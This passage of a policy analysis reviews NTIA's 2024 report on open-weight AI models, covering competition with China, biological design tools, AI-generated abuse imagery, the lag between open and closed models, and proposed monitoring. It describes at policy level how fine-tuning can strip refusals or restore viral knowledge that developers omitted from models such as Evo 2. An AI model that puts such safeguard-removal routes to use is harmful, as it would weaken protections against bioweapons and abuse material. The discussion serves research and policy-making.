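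The claim that people can remove a model's safeguards cheaply therefore still holds for refusals and for most attempts at unlearning, but it is weaker for knowledge that a developer kept out of the model from the beginning. Developers can now leave some of the most dangerous knowledge out of a model before publishing its weights, an option that NTIA's commenters could not count on in March 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, still describes the general problem much as these groups did, including that a release cannot be reversed and that use goes unmonitored.

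### American weights and rival states

Withers thought that publishing weights gave the United States no particular security advantage, because people at home and abroad can run the same model. He argued that adversaries might gain more from it, for three reasons. Models that nobody can monitor or restrict are especially useful to them. Countries with weaker models benefit most from access to stronger ones. And American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories can buy, but a laboratory that downloads a finished model doesn't need those chips to train it. The Bureau of Industry and Security had cited dual-use foundation models as a concern when it tightened the chip controls in 2023.

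NTIA adopted and extended this argument, writing that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Companies in a rival country could put the money they saved on training into better products, and governments could use it to recruit talent. Armed forces could run an open model where network connections are poor, and the American developer would never learn of it.

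But NTIA counted much the same behaviour as a benefit in other countries. It reasoned that if foreign states could use American open models, they might not build their own, and the United States would then have more influence over global norms for AI. Withers noted that an adversary might also come to depend on American models at the expense of its own research, much as it might with American chips. If so, publishing weights would help a rival in the short run and hold it back later. NTIA said that this trade-off was uncertain and varied by country.

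The most specific evidence was Withers's statement that leading Chinese laboratories had trained their own models using the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama, with similar levels of performance. NTIA cited it to show that rivals can learn from open models how to build their own. The example does show that, but it is weak support for restricting weights. The laboratories trained their own weights, so they still needed chips and data. They took a design from Meta, which had described it in published papers. Withers wrote that insights into architecture and training can have a more lasting effect than the weights, although releasing the weights necessarily reveals the architecture. A government that wanted to keep the design secret would have to restrict research papers too, which would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment than a rule about weights.

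The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how such borrowing can develop. Its first large language model, described in a January 2024 paper, largely followed Llama's design. By the end of that year it had released DeepSeek-V3, whose architecture its own engineers had largely developed. In January 2025 it published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems in long chains of reasoning. With R1 it released six smaller models, made by training existing open models on R1's output. Two were based on Llama and four on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models. DeepSeek was still using American weights, but it also had a good Chinese alternative.

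Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model into a military tool. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised, and that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was spending so heavily on AI itself. The episode confirms that rivals will use American weights in this way, but it does not show that they gained an advantage they could not have got from a Chinese model. Chinese models of similar or better quality were available by then.

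Chinese and American companies now borrow from each other. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones in Hugging Face downloads over the previous year, with about 17 per cent against just under 16 per cent. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models.

The later success of Chinese developers weakens the case for limits based on rivalry with China. Withers had made his strategy conditional on the American lead. As Chinese models improve, more American models are only slightly ahead of them and so qualify for release under his threshold. His argument about chip controls is also weaker if Chinese laboratories can train strong models themselves. However, nobody can say how much longer they would have needed if Meta had never published Llama, so their success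 doesn't show whether American openness helped them considerably or they would have succeeded anyway.

### What NTIA accepted and why it declined limits

NTIA came closer to the safety groups than its main recommendation suggests. It accepted that releases are irreversible, that developers lose control of open models, and that the government had to prepare for more dangerous ones. It advised the government to set criteria for which dual-use foundation models should undergo testing before their weights become widely available, and to publish the results as far as possible. It also kept restrictions as a future option.

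NTIA declined to recommend restrictions on open weights in 2024, first because it found too little evidence of marginal risk. It added that prohibiting releases would cut off some of the evidence the government needed, since researchers and regulators learn from open models. Restrictions could also slow research on safety and bias, and drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. If those countries kept publishing weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. Restrictions on dual-use foundation models would also miss some existing harms, because people were making sexual abuse imagery with models too small to fall into that category.

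The point about lost evidence is a good objection to a flat ban but a much weaker one to what most of these commenters proposed. A staged release like the one Barrett wanted produces evidence about how people use a model before the developer irreversibly releases the weights. Structured access does too, and it can let vetted researchers work with the weights themselves. NTIA listed both among the possible restrictions but weighed the advantages and drawbacks of restrictions as a group. It did observe that targeted restrictions might have less serious drawbacks than broad ones. Its case against limits is weakest on a mandatory delay for the most capable models, because it did not explain why the drawbacks would have been too great.

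The behaviour of other countries gives supporters of openness a better argument. The Center for Data Innovation expected restrictions to fail at reducing the risk and wanted American officials to defend open models abroad. Chinese releases have made its case more persuasive since March 2024. If a foreign laboratory has already published a comparable model, an American release adds little marginal risk, as defined in the academic comment that Stanford HAI published. RAND's advice to consider who could re-create a model supports a similar conclusion.

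The safety groups can reply that a delay is useful even when a rival eventually catches up. Suppose an American company has a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and a foreign laboratory will publish an equally good one nine months later. If the American company offers its model only through an API during those months, software makers can use it to find and repair their own flaws before attackers have a copy that nobody can monitor. OpenAI suggested something similar to NTIA when it proposed giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to a risky model. The delay helps only if defenders use it, and its length depends on how far open models trail closed ones, which the commenters estimated differently. The argument also applies only to a model that is ahead of everything already available for download, so it supports limits on only the few most advanced models,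 roughly as Withers suggested.

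## Comments on biological design tools and child sexual abuse imagery

Most commenters argued about open models in general. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, each focused on a specific harm. Johns Hopkins was worried about future models that might help someone start a pandemic, and Thorn about image generators that offenders were already using. NTIA saw no evidence yet that open models added to the risk of a pandemic. It found that they did add to the risk of child sexual abuse imagery, but it recommended no restrictions on weights for either harm.

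### Evo and the Johns Hopkins comment

Developers train biological design tools on data such as DNA or protein sequences. The tools can generate sequences that nobody has recorded, whereas language models mostly provide information that people have already written down. Scientists want this ability for vaccines and medicines, but it also worries biosecurity specialists.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) uses Evo, a new model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, as its main example. With 7 billion parameters, Evo was too small to count as a dual-use foundation model under the executive order. The center still applied its recommendations to broad biological design tools because it expected these tools to keep growing.

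Evo's developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as people, animals and plants, out of its training data. Johns Hopkins knew of nothing technical that would stop someone who obtained that data from adding it for a fraction of what Evo had cost. Less than a month after the release, others had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease, and medical researchers use their shells to deliver gene therapies, but the example shows that people who download a model's weights can train it on data its developer chose to omit.

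The center accepted the test of marginal risk and conceded that the small studies of planning for biological attacks had so far been reassuring. It gave three reasons for caution:

- In OpenAI's study, people with GPT-4 had scored higher on all five measures, although the differences were small enough to be chance.
- Nobody had tested language models trained on specialist literature, or language models and design tools used together. The center also knew of no published evaluation of what tools like Evo would add.
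- Laboratory skill, which had been a barrier to turning a plan into a weapon, might matter less as machines took over more of the work.

Johns Hopkins wanted the government to develop tests for whether a model helps people recreate or invent viruses that could cause a pandemic, and to consider mandatory limits where the risks of open access exceed the benefits. Vaccine developers and cell biologists might still need access to such models. Johns Hopkins also wanted the Commerce Department to prepare export controls on model weights but not impose them yet.

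The center points out in a footnote that the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on materials and technology for chemical and biological weapons, exempts software "in the public domain". Its members might have to change that rule before their controls could cover weights that a developer had posted online. NTIA quotes CSET as saying that structured access is difficult because academic laboratories make most design tools and often lack the time, money and infrastructure to run an API.

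### What NTIA concluded about biology

NTIA accepted much of this. It distinguished language models from design tools, which might create new information, and said that sufficiently capable design tools "of any scale" belonged in the discussion. It also said that future models might pose a risk if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected data about weapons.

NTIA's finding that no current model offered more help than the internet went further than the evidence. NTIA cites no supporting study at that point, and the endnote gives only a possible counterexample, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Nearby passages rely on RAND's experiment with language models, which is weak evidence about biological design tools. It would have been accurate to say that nobody had published a measurement for those tools. After NTIA's report, Johns Hopkins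 Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI*, sent to the US AI Safety Institute in December 2024, still found very few public methods for evaluating the risks of biological models.

NTIA quoted the center's point about missing evaluations, but in an endnote to a sentence saying that restrictions might make biological weapons harder to develop. The quotation doesn't support that sentence, because it is about what nobody had tested.

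The agency called for more research and wanted analysts to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately and consider the whole process of making a weapon. It also drew up a sample decision table for weapons risks. This was close to what the Johns Hopkins center had asked for, since it hadn't wanted immediate controls either. They differed more on urgency, as the center wanted the government to plan for a "reasonable probability" that open models would one day give meaningful help to people seeking biological weapons.

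### Thorn and the finding on abuse imagery

In the passage NTIA quotes, Thorn called the misuse of "broadly shared and open source foundation models" to make child sexual abuse material a harm "occurring today". Offenders were altering innocent pictures of children to extort them, and children were using such images to bully others.

According to another Thorn publication, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), synthetic images do harm even when they show no real child, because they add to the huge amount of material police already have to search to find a child in immediate danger. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn adds that the images are increasingly difficult to tell from photographs, and that offenders mainly use open-source and other broadly shared models to make them.

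NTIA agreed, and here it found an increase in marginal risk over both closed models and older technology. Making realistic fakes used to take a lot of time and skill with photo-editing software. Now a user needs only a set of images to fine-tune an open model and can then produce any number of fakes, which may overwhelm platforms' moderators and the police. A company that runs a closed model can block such requests. NTIA applied the same finding to nonconsensual intimate images of adults, but noted that the best-known case, the fake images of Taylor Swift in early 2024, came from a closed model.

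### Why the finding led to no restriction

NTIA used 10 billion parameters as its cut-off for the executive order's size threshold. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image generator at the centre of its discussion, has 860 million. In July 2024 the agency knew of no open text-to-image model above the cut-off, so its section on social harms extrapolated from smaller models. A rule for dual-use foundation models would not have covered the models that offenders used.

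NTIA observed that Evo seemed to meet most of the order's other conditions, and that some design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. It suggested ten factors for a better definition, including a model's training data, the range of tasks it can perform, its test results and its number of users, but left the new definition to future work. NTIA could also have recommended a separate rule for image generators, since it had already found that they added risk.

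An image generator soon exceeded the cut-off of 10 billion parameters that had separated such models from those the order covered. On 1 August 2024, two days after the report, the German company Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1, an image generator with 12 billion parameters, and published the weights of two versions. Nothing suggests that exceeding the cut-off made FLUX.1 more suitable for abuse than its smaller predecessors.

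A second reason was that the models had already been released. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* points out that developers released the early image generators with few controls against training them on explicit content, and that people still use versions of them. The company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other copies continued to circulate.

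This reason is much weaker for biology, because the government can still prevent the release of a dangerous design tool that nobody has built yet, though it has little evidence about such a tool.

NTIA thought the most effective measures would often target what happens after a model's weights are released. These measures work whichever model someone used. For harmful content, NTIA suggested better platform moderation and support for victims. For weapons, it suggested controlling physical materials and limiting access to dangerous datasets.

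Thorn also wanted action at earlier stages. Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a comment to NIST, describes a working group of AI companies that had been drafting safety measures since July 2023. Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* summarises Thorn's view that developers can reduce the risk, and that sites hosting models can too, by removing some of them. A developer can clean its training data and still publish its weights, so such measures need not restrict openness.

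The companies acted on these commitments unevenly. Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* (2024) covers Civitai, a site where users share image models, and Metaphysic, which makes AI-generated video. Of the nine commitments, Civitai had no gaps on one, had made some progress on four and had not started on two. The other two did not apply. Metaphysic had no gaps on four. Both companies reported their own progress, so these results may overstate it.

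### Evidence on biology since the report

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports the best experiment so far on whether language models help beginners in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a favourable measure afterwards.

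| Result | With language models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

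The trial supports NTIA's view that information is not the only barrier, since more than nine in ten participants did not finish, whichever tools they had. But only four people in one group and five in the other finished, so the trial could detect only a very large effect on the main outcome. The results also do not cover experts, design tools or models released after mid-2025. Because the trial did not compare open models with closed ones, it cannot measure the risk that publishing weights adds.

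The companies that make the leading closed models had become more cautious before or during the trial. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company claimed to have proved that its model gave such help. Still, these decisions are hard to reconcile with a confident statement that no model offers more than the internet, and NTIA had itself proposed using closed models as an early warning of what open ones would do.

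Design tools have also advanced. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2 in February 2025 and published its weights. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, enough to meet the size condition in the order, which President Trump had revoked a month earlier. In September 2025 Samuel King and colleagues reported using Evo models to design working viruses that infect only bacteria. Most of their designs failed in the laboratory, but the successes show that such tools can produce something new.

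Evo 2's developers again left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data, and reported that the model performed poorly on them. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), James Black and colleagues tested whether that protection would last. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had omitted and recovered some of the missing ability to make predictions about such viruses, though the results were modest. Their experiment supports the center's March 2024 warning that a developer's omission can be undone. It also suggests that restricting access to the sensitive data may be the most useful control, since an attacker would need that data to undo the omission.

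### Abuse imagery since the report

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The foundation said in July 2025 that offenders appeared to be making the most realistic videos by fine-tuning freely available models. This weakens the argument that restrictions would have come too late. Image generators were already public in 2024, but most models capable of realistic video were released later, and a rule for future releases could have covered them.

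American figures are harder to interpret. *Generative AI*, a study of the threat to children, notes that 4,700 of the about 36 million reports sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2023 included verified AI-generated material. The center counted 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. But Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse material in data it had collected to train AI. Amazon's reports mostly concern existing images, so the 2025 total greatly overstates the growth in AI-generated ones.

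Closed models have caused harm too, since a company's control over its model helps only if the company exercises that control. In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, before the company restricted the feature.

Legislators have mostly regulated what happens after a model is released, as NTIA preferred. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. It gave platforms a year to set up a process, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act places no duties on developers who publish weights. Senators introduced the bill in June 2024, a month before NTIA's report came out, so the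 report did not inspire it.

The courts may limit how far such laws reach into private use. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for privately possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, on First Amendment grounds, but let charges of producing and distributing them proceed. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal. If the ruling stands, the government will have less power over wholly synthetic images that people keep on their own computers, where platforms cannot detect them.

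Britain has moved closer to regulating the models themselves. In February 2025 the government introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse material. The offence covers models of any size that are built or adapted for abuse, and leaves general-purpose image generators legal. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers check whether models can make such material. Developers had been wary of doing this because creating the images is illegal even in a test.

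## Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones

NTIA hoped that tests of closed models would give early warning of what open models could do later, but the value of that warning depends on how long open models take to catch up. In sub-question 1.b of its request, the agency asked whether anyone could "generally estimate" the time between the deployment of a closed model and the deployment of an open model with similar performance on relevant tasks, and how that time might change.

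In its report, NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway". It expected restrictions to work best during this period, since nobody can recall published weights. Congress has some chance of passing a law in time if the lag is eighteen months, but if it is only four, the government can do little that it has not prepared beforehand.

NTIA wanted the government to track how far open models trail closed ones, but it described the lag only as "months or years". In an endnote, it quoted eight commenters who had answered the question.

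### The eight answers

| Commenter | Answer | Basis or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | About 1.5 years | Benchmark scores of the leading open and closed models |
| Unlearn.AI | 6 months to 1 year behind OpenAI's closed models | People's ratings of the models' performance |
| Stability AI | About 28 months for GPT-2, then 8 to 10 months for GPT-3.5 | Release dates of models with similar benchmark scores |
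| Databricks | "Not far behind", and the gap may be closing | Pace of development at the major open and closed developers |
| Meta | No general estimate possible | Too many variables, including developers' business models |
| Hugging Face | "Timelines vary" | Depends on a model's usefulness and cost |
| EleutherAI | Hard to predict reliably | Depends on funding |
| CSET | No figure | Best to ask the developers directly |

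Stability AI counted the months between a closed model and the first open model to come close to it on common benchmarks. It counted about 28 months from GPT-2 to EleutherAI's GPT-J. From GPT-3.5, it counted about eight months to Llama 2 and about ten to Falcon-180B.

The choice of starting points makes this decline look steeper than it was. OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights in November 2019, nine months after announcing the model, so the wait for an open equivalent was much shorter than 28 months. For GPT-3.5, Stability AI evidently counted from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists an earlier GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI made available in March 2022. Llama 2 arrived sixteen months after that earlier model.

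The method also leaves out any closed model that no open model has matched yet. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and open models were still behind it when Stability AI wrote its comment a year later. That lag was already longer than either of Stability AI's figures for GPT-3.5, but it could not be included until an open model matched GPT-4.

The Center for AI Policy's estimate of 1.5 years compares the best open models with the best closed ones at a single point in time, so it includes all of GPT-4's lead. This probably explains much of the difference between its estimate and Stability AI's. The passage NTIA quotes doesn't include the names of the benchmarks or models, so the estimate is hard to check.

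Unlearn.AI, a company that uses AI to model patients in clinical trials, based its estimate on human ratings, which can favour a model that writes pleasantly but fails at harder tasks. The company offered the figure only as an example. It said that open image-recognition models had caught up relatively quickly, and that applications needing specialised knowledge or data might take longer.

Some of the estimates also favored the organizations that gave them, though Unlearn.AI had less at stake than the others. A long lag helps the Center for AI Policy's case, because limits on weights are more worthwhile if open models are well behind. Stability AI and Databricks benefit from a short lag because their customers want competitive open models.

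Among the commenters who declined to give a figure, EleutherAI had the best reason. It said that the main obstacle for open models was money, which could disappear "at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals". Past release dates are of little use for predicting future ones if the next open model depends on one executive's decision. Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) lists computing costs, access to training data and possible anti-competitive conduct by the original developers among the factors that affect the gap.

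Meta's reason is odder, because one of its variables was whether people download Llama 2 from Meta or use it through a cloud service such as Azure. That may affect when a business starts using a model, but not when the model's abilities match those of a closed one.

CSET suggested asking the developers, which is sensible because they know their own test results and release plans. But CSET added that developers might be unwilling to answer and had no obligation to.

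### Reasons to expect a longer lag

NTIA's endnote leaves out the most detailed answer about the future, which came from Withers at the Center for a New American Security. He thought the lag might grow, for four reasons:

- Training costs were rising, and giving away the weights makes it harder to earn the money back.
- The leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. Google and OpenAI had described many of the ideas behind earlier language models in papers, but the developers of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 said little about how they had built them.
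- Good public text was running short, so the next models would depend more on data that a company had bought or generated.
- Closed developers were selling cheaper and faster versions of their models, which took away a traditional advantage of open ones.

His example was Mistral, which had published the weights of its earlier flagship models but kept Mistral Large closed. Its chief executive asked for "a little patience" and said that having only 1,500 Nvidia chips had limited what the company could do.

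Withers was right that individual companies would withdraw. Meta did so, at least for a time, when it kept Muse Spark closed. But Chinese developers took their place, and cost proved a smaller barrier than he expected. Matching a result seems to cost much less than achieving it first. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open model that scores 148 on Epoch's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI did, although it calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

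Secrecy about training methods also gives a company only partial protection from competitors. If the company sells access to a model, competitors can collect the model's answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation.

### Measurements since October 2025

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. In October 2025, Epoch reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated the estimate for Epoch with data from January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months.

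For each day in that period, they took the highest-scoring open model, found the most recent date on which the best available model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations.

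The 5 per cent rule is generous to open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and was five months old by then. Under the rule, Kimi K2.6 could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro even though it was probably a little worse. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model to have the higher score, the average gap rose to six months.

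The true gap may be even larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's index, the four-month gap would be seven or eight months. It also warned, however, that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may degrade the models' performance.

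The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test based on photographs of IKEA furniture.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months in hacking, one of the dangers NTIA's commenters had in mind. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network by themselves. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

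The range of four to seven months understates how far the other open model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro, trails closed models. In the simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier that was not the best at hacking even then. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

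AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking appears to have shrunk, while Epoch's general figure grew slightly. Both results can be true because they cover different skills and periods.

AISI also warned that its result did not show how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

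Such a result is hard to express in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated from another index that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on that index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. An open model can quickly match a recent closed model and still score well below the newest one.

### Which commenters came closest

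Unlearn.AI's range of six months to a year best matches later estimates. It is longer than Epoch's averages, but it includes Epoch's stricter figure of six months and most of AISI's range for 2025. Stability AI's estimate of eight to ten months also falls within Unlearn.AI's range, although its method was flawed.

The Center for AI Policy's estimate of 1.5 years was fair for GPT-4, the closed model that mattered most in March 2024, although it looks much too long beside an average of three months. In Epoch's October 2025 data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 122. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, scores 125, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, scores 128. Meta's model came out sixteen months after GPT-4 was first released.

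An average lag of three months can include longer waits for individual models. GPT-4's score is especially uncertain, and its plausible range in Epoch's newer data is about 122 to 134. If Epoch also applied its 5 per cent rule to the earlier period, weaker open models would have counted as level with GPT-4 well before any open model passed it.

Databricks was right that the gap might be closing. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated R1 that came within a point of OpenAI's o1, a closed model from December 2024. Withers predicted a longer lag, which did not happen in 2025 but still may, given the slight rise in Epoch's figure and the results for Kimi K3.

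These comparisons are rough. Unlearn.AI and Stability AI gave figures for particular models, Epoch averaged over hundreds of days and many kinds of task, and AISI tested only hacking and cautioned against applying its result to anything else. None of them measured the lag in biology, so the government cannot assume it would have four months, or any other period, to respond to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

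### What a government can do in a few months

NTIA delivered its report, which contained only advice, nine months after President Biden's October 2023 order. If open models had trailed closed ones by four months, the lag Epoch measured in 2026, an open model could have matched the best closed model of October 2023 before NTIA finished the report.

A policy of monitoring first can therefore work only if the government decides in advance which test result will trigger action and makes sure that some agency has the legal power to act. If officials began to debate these matters only after a closed model had shown a dangerous ability, an open model would probably catch up before they finished. This would be a smaller problem if the lag were eighteen months, as the Center for AI Policy estimated.

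The government can gain time by testing closed models before their release. Epoch points out that companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. An agency with access to those models could start preparing for a new capability before the public knew it existed. If it relied on published benchmarks instead, it would start later and might underestimate how far ahead the closed models were.

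Even a well-prepared American government could not restrict the open models that came closest to closed ones in these measurements, because their developers were Chinese. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. They could use it as OpenAI suggested to NTIA, by getting early access to the best closed models. This would need no new law, but software makers and the organisations that run their products would have to find and fix flaws within months.

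## The recommendation to monitor, and what was done with it

Before advising the government to monitor open models and prepare to act, NTIA compared that policy with restricting the release of weights and with accepting or promoting openness.

### Three policies compared

| Policy | Arguments for it | Arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the availability of weights | May make biological weapons harder to develop; may stop rival countries from building on advanced American models | Makes advanced models less transparent; slows safety research; may drive investment and talent abroad; does little if other countries keep publishing weights |
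| Monitor and prepare | Gives the government time to hire experts; lets it aim measures at particular risks; keeps the benefits of open models in the meantime | Costs the government a good deal; burdens companies, especially small ones; may expose trade secrets |
| Accept or promote openness | Burdens developers least; helps small firms and researchers; may help universities regain ground they have lost to companies | Leaves the government less able to understand new risks; may spread dangerous abilities widely; may raise public spending on cyber defence |

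The main objection to openness, that the government would understand less about the risks, applies more to a hands-off policy than to subsidies. Under a hands-off policy, developers and researchers would look for the risks themselves, and the government might learn of a danger late. A government that subsidises open models can still test them, and can make testing a condition of the subsidy. NTIA did not distinguish between these policies when it raised the objection.

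Besides monitoring, NTIA recommended that the government fund research on how open models can benefit people, and said it could use subsidies to support them. It gave the example of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers access to computing power and other tools.

The case for monitoring depended on doing it well. Otherwise, NTIA warned, it could drain public money without substantially reducing the risks.

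### What the agency concluded

NTIA judged the evidence on marginal risks and benefits insufficient to "definitively conclude" either that restrictions were warranted or that they "will never be appropriate in the future". It therefore advised against restricting the weights of dual-use foundation models for the time being but kept the option open for certain future models.

The finding about future restrictions is less informative than the one about current restrictions, because hardly any evidence could show that a restriction will never be appropriate. Whether to restrict weights in July 2024 was an ordinary policy question, and governments often answer such questions without conclusive evidence. The report also leaves unclear how much evidence the agency wanted, because the executive summary and conclusion use the word "definitively" but the recommendation itself does not.

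The report's standard for future action varies too. In one passage, the government may restrict weights if the risks "sufficiently outweigh" the benefits, and in another the risks must "substantially outweigh" them. An official who thought a model's risks slightly outweighed its benefits might be able to act under the looser wording but not the stricter one.

A fact sheet that NTIA (2024) issued with the report gave a third version of the recommendation, in which the government should refrain from restricting weights "for currently available systems". The report's advice also covered new releases. The fact sheet's version is a much smaller concession to openness, since nobody can take back weights that are already public.

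### Collect, evaluate, act

The monitoring plan begins with collecting evidence. NTIA wanted the government to standardise tests and to encourage audits of certain closed models, or require them where it had the authority. Closed models ahead of the best open ones mattered most because they could serve as an early warning. Independent researchers would get grants, computing time and access to some closed models.

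Officials would also keep a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have one or more indicators, each with a threshold, and a list of possible responses. Some indicators would be technical, such as how well an AI agent can act on the world outside its computer, and others social, such as how many people use a system or how easily they can buy the materials for a weapon. When an indicator reached its threshold, the government "should consider intervening".

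To evaluate the evidence, the government would measure how much time it has to make policy, better define which models need attention, and hire lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers.

The most severe option was for the government to forbid a developer from offering a model to the public, even through an API. It could instead forbid only the publication of weights, set rules for structured access, or order hosting platforms not to carry certain models. NTIA thought such restrictions needed "significant evidence of risk". It suggested that export law or a new act of Congress might provide the authority, but did not examine the legal question in detail. Other actions, such as better phishing filters, would not restrict access to the weights.

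### Ten factors for choosing models to watch

Parameter count had proved a poor guide to a model's abilities. NTIA thought the computing power used in training could serve as a first filter, but expected any fixed number to become outdated. It listed ten factors that policymakers should consider:

1. the number of parameters;
2. the computing resources needed for training;
3. the training data, including its quality, its confidentiality and how hard it would be to reproduce;
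4. the architecture and training methods;
5. versatility, or the types of task the model can perform;
6. potential risks, meaning identified uses that cause specific harms;
7. access and adoption, or how many people, organisations and systems use the model or feel its effects;
8. emergence, the ability to do things the developer did not train it to do;
9. performance on particular tests;
10. the kinds of information it can process, such as text, images or genetic data.

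Such a definition could cover a small model trained on secret weapons data and leave out a much larger one that only summarises documents. But the agency said the importance of each factor would vary with the situation and gave no method for combining them, so two regulators could use the same list and disagree about the same model.

Timing is also a problem, because a developer knows the parameter count, training data and architecture before release but can only guess how many people will adopt the model. Adoption can help an agency decide which published models to watch, but it is of little use for deciding whether a developer may publish one.

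### The sample table for weapons

In an appendix, NTIA showed how one entry in the risk portfolio might work. The risk was that AI would let more people make a weapon, and let them do it in smaller teams, which would make a domestic attack more likely. Experts would ask how much training someone needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and where that person could get the materials. Each pair of answers leads to a set of measures to consider:

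| Where the person can get materials | Average adult | Relevant bachelor's degree, or hobbyist | Relevant master's degree | Relevant doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
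| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

"Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting access to specific materials. "Fine-tuning" means placing security controls on customers who use an API to fine-tune a closed model on, for example, biological data.

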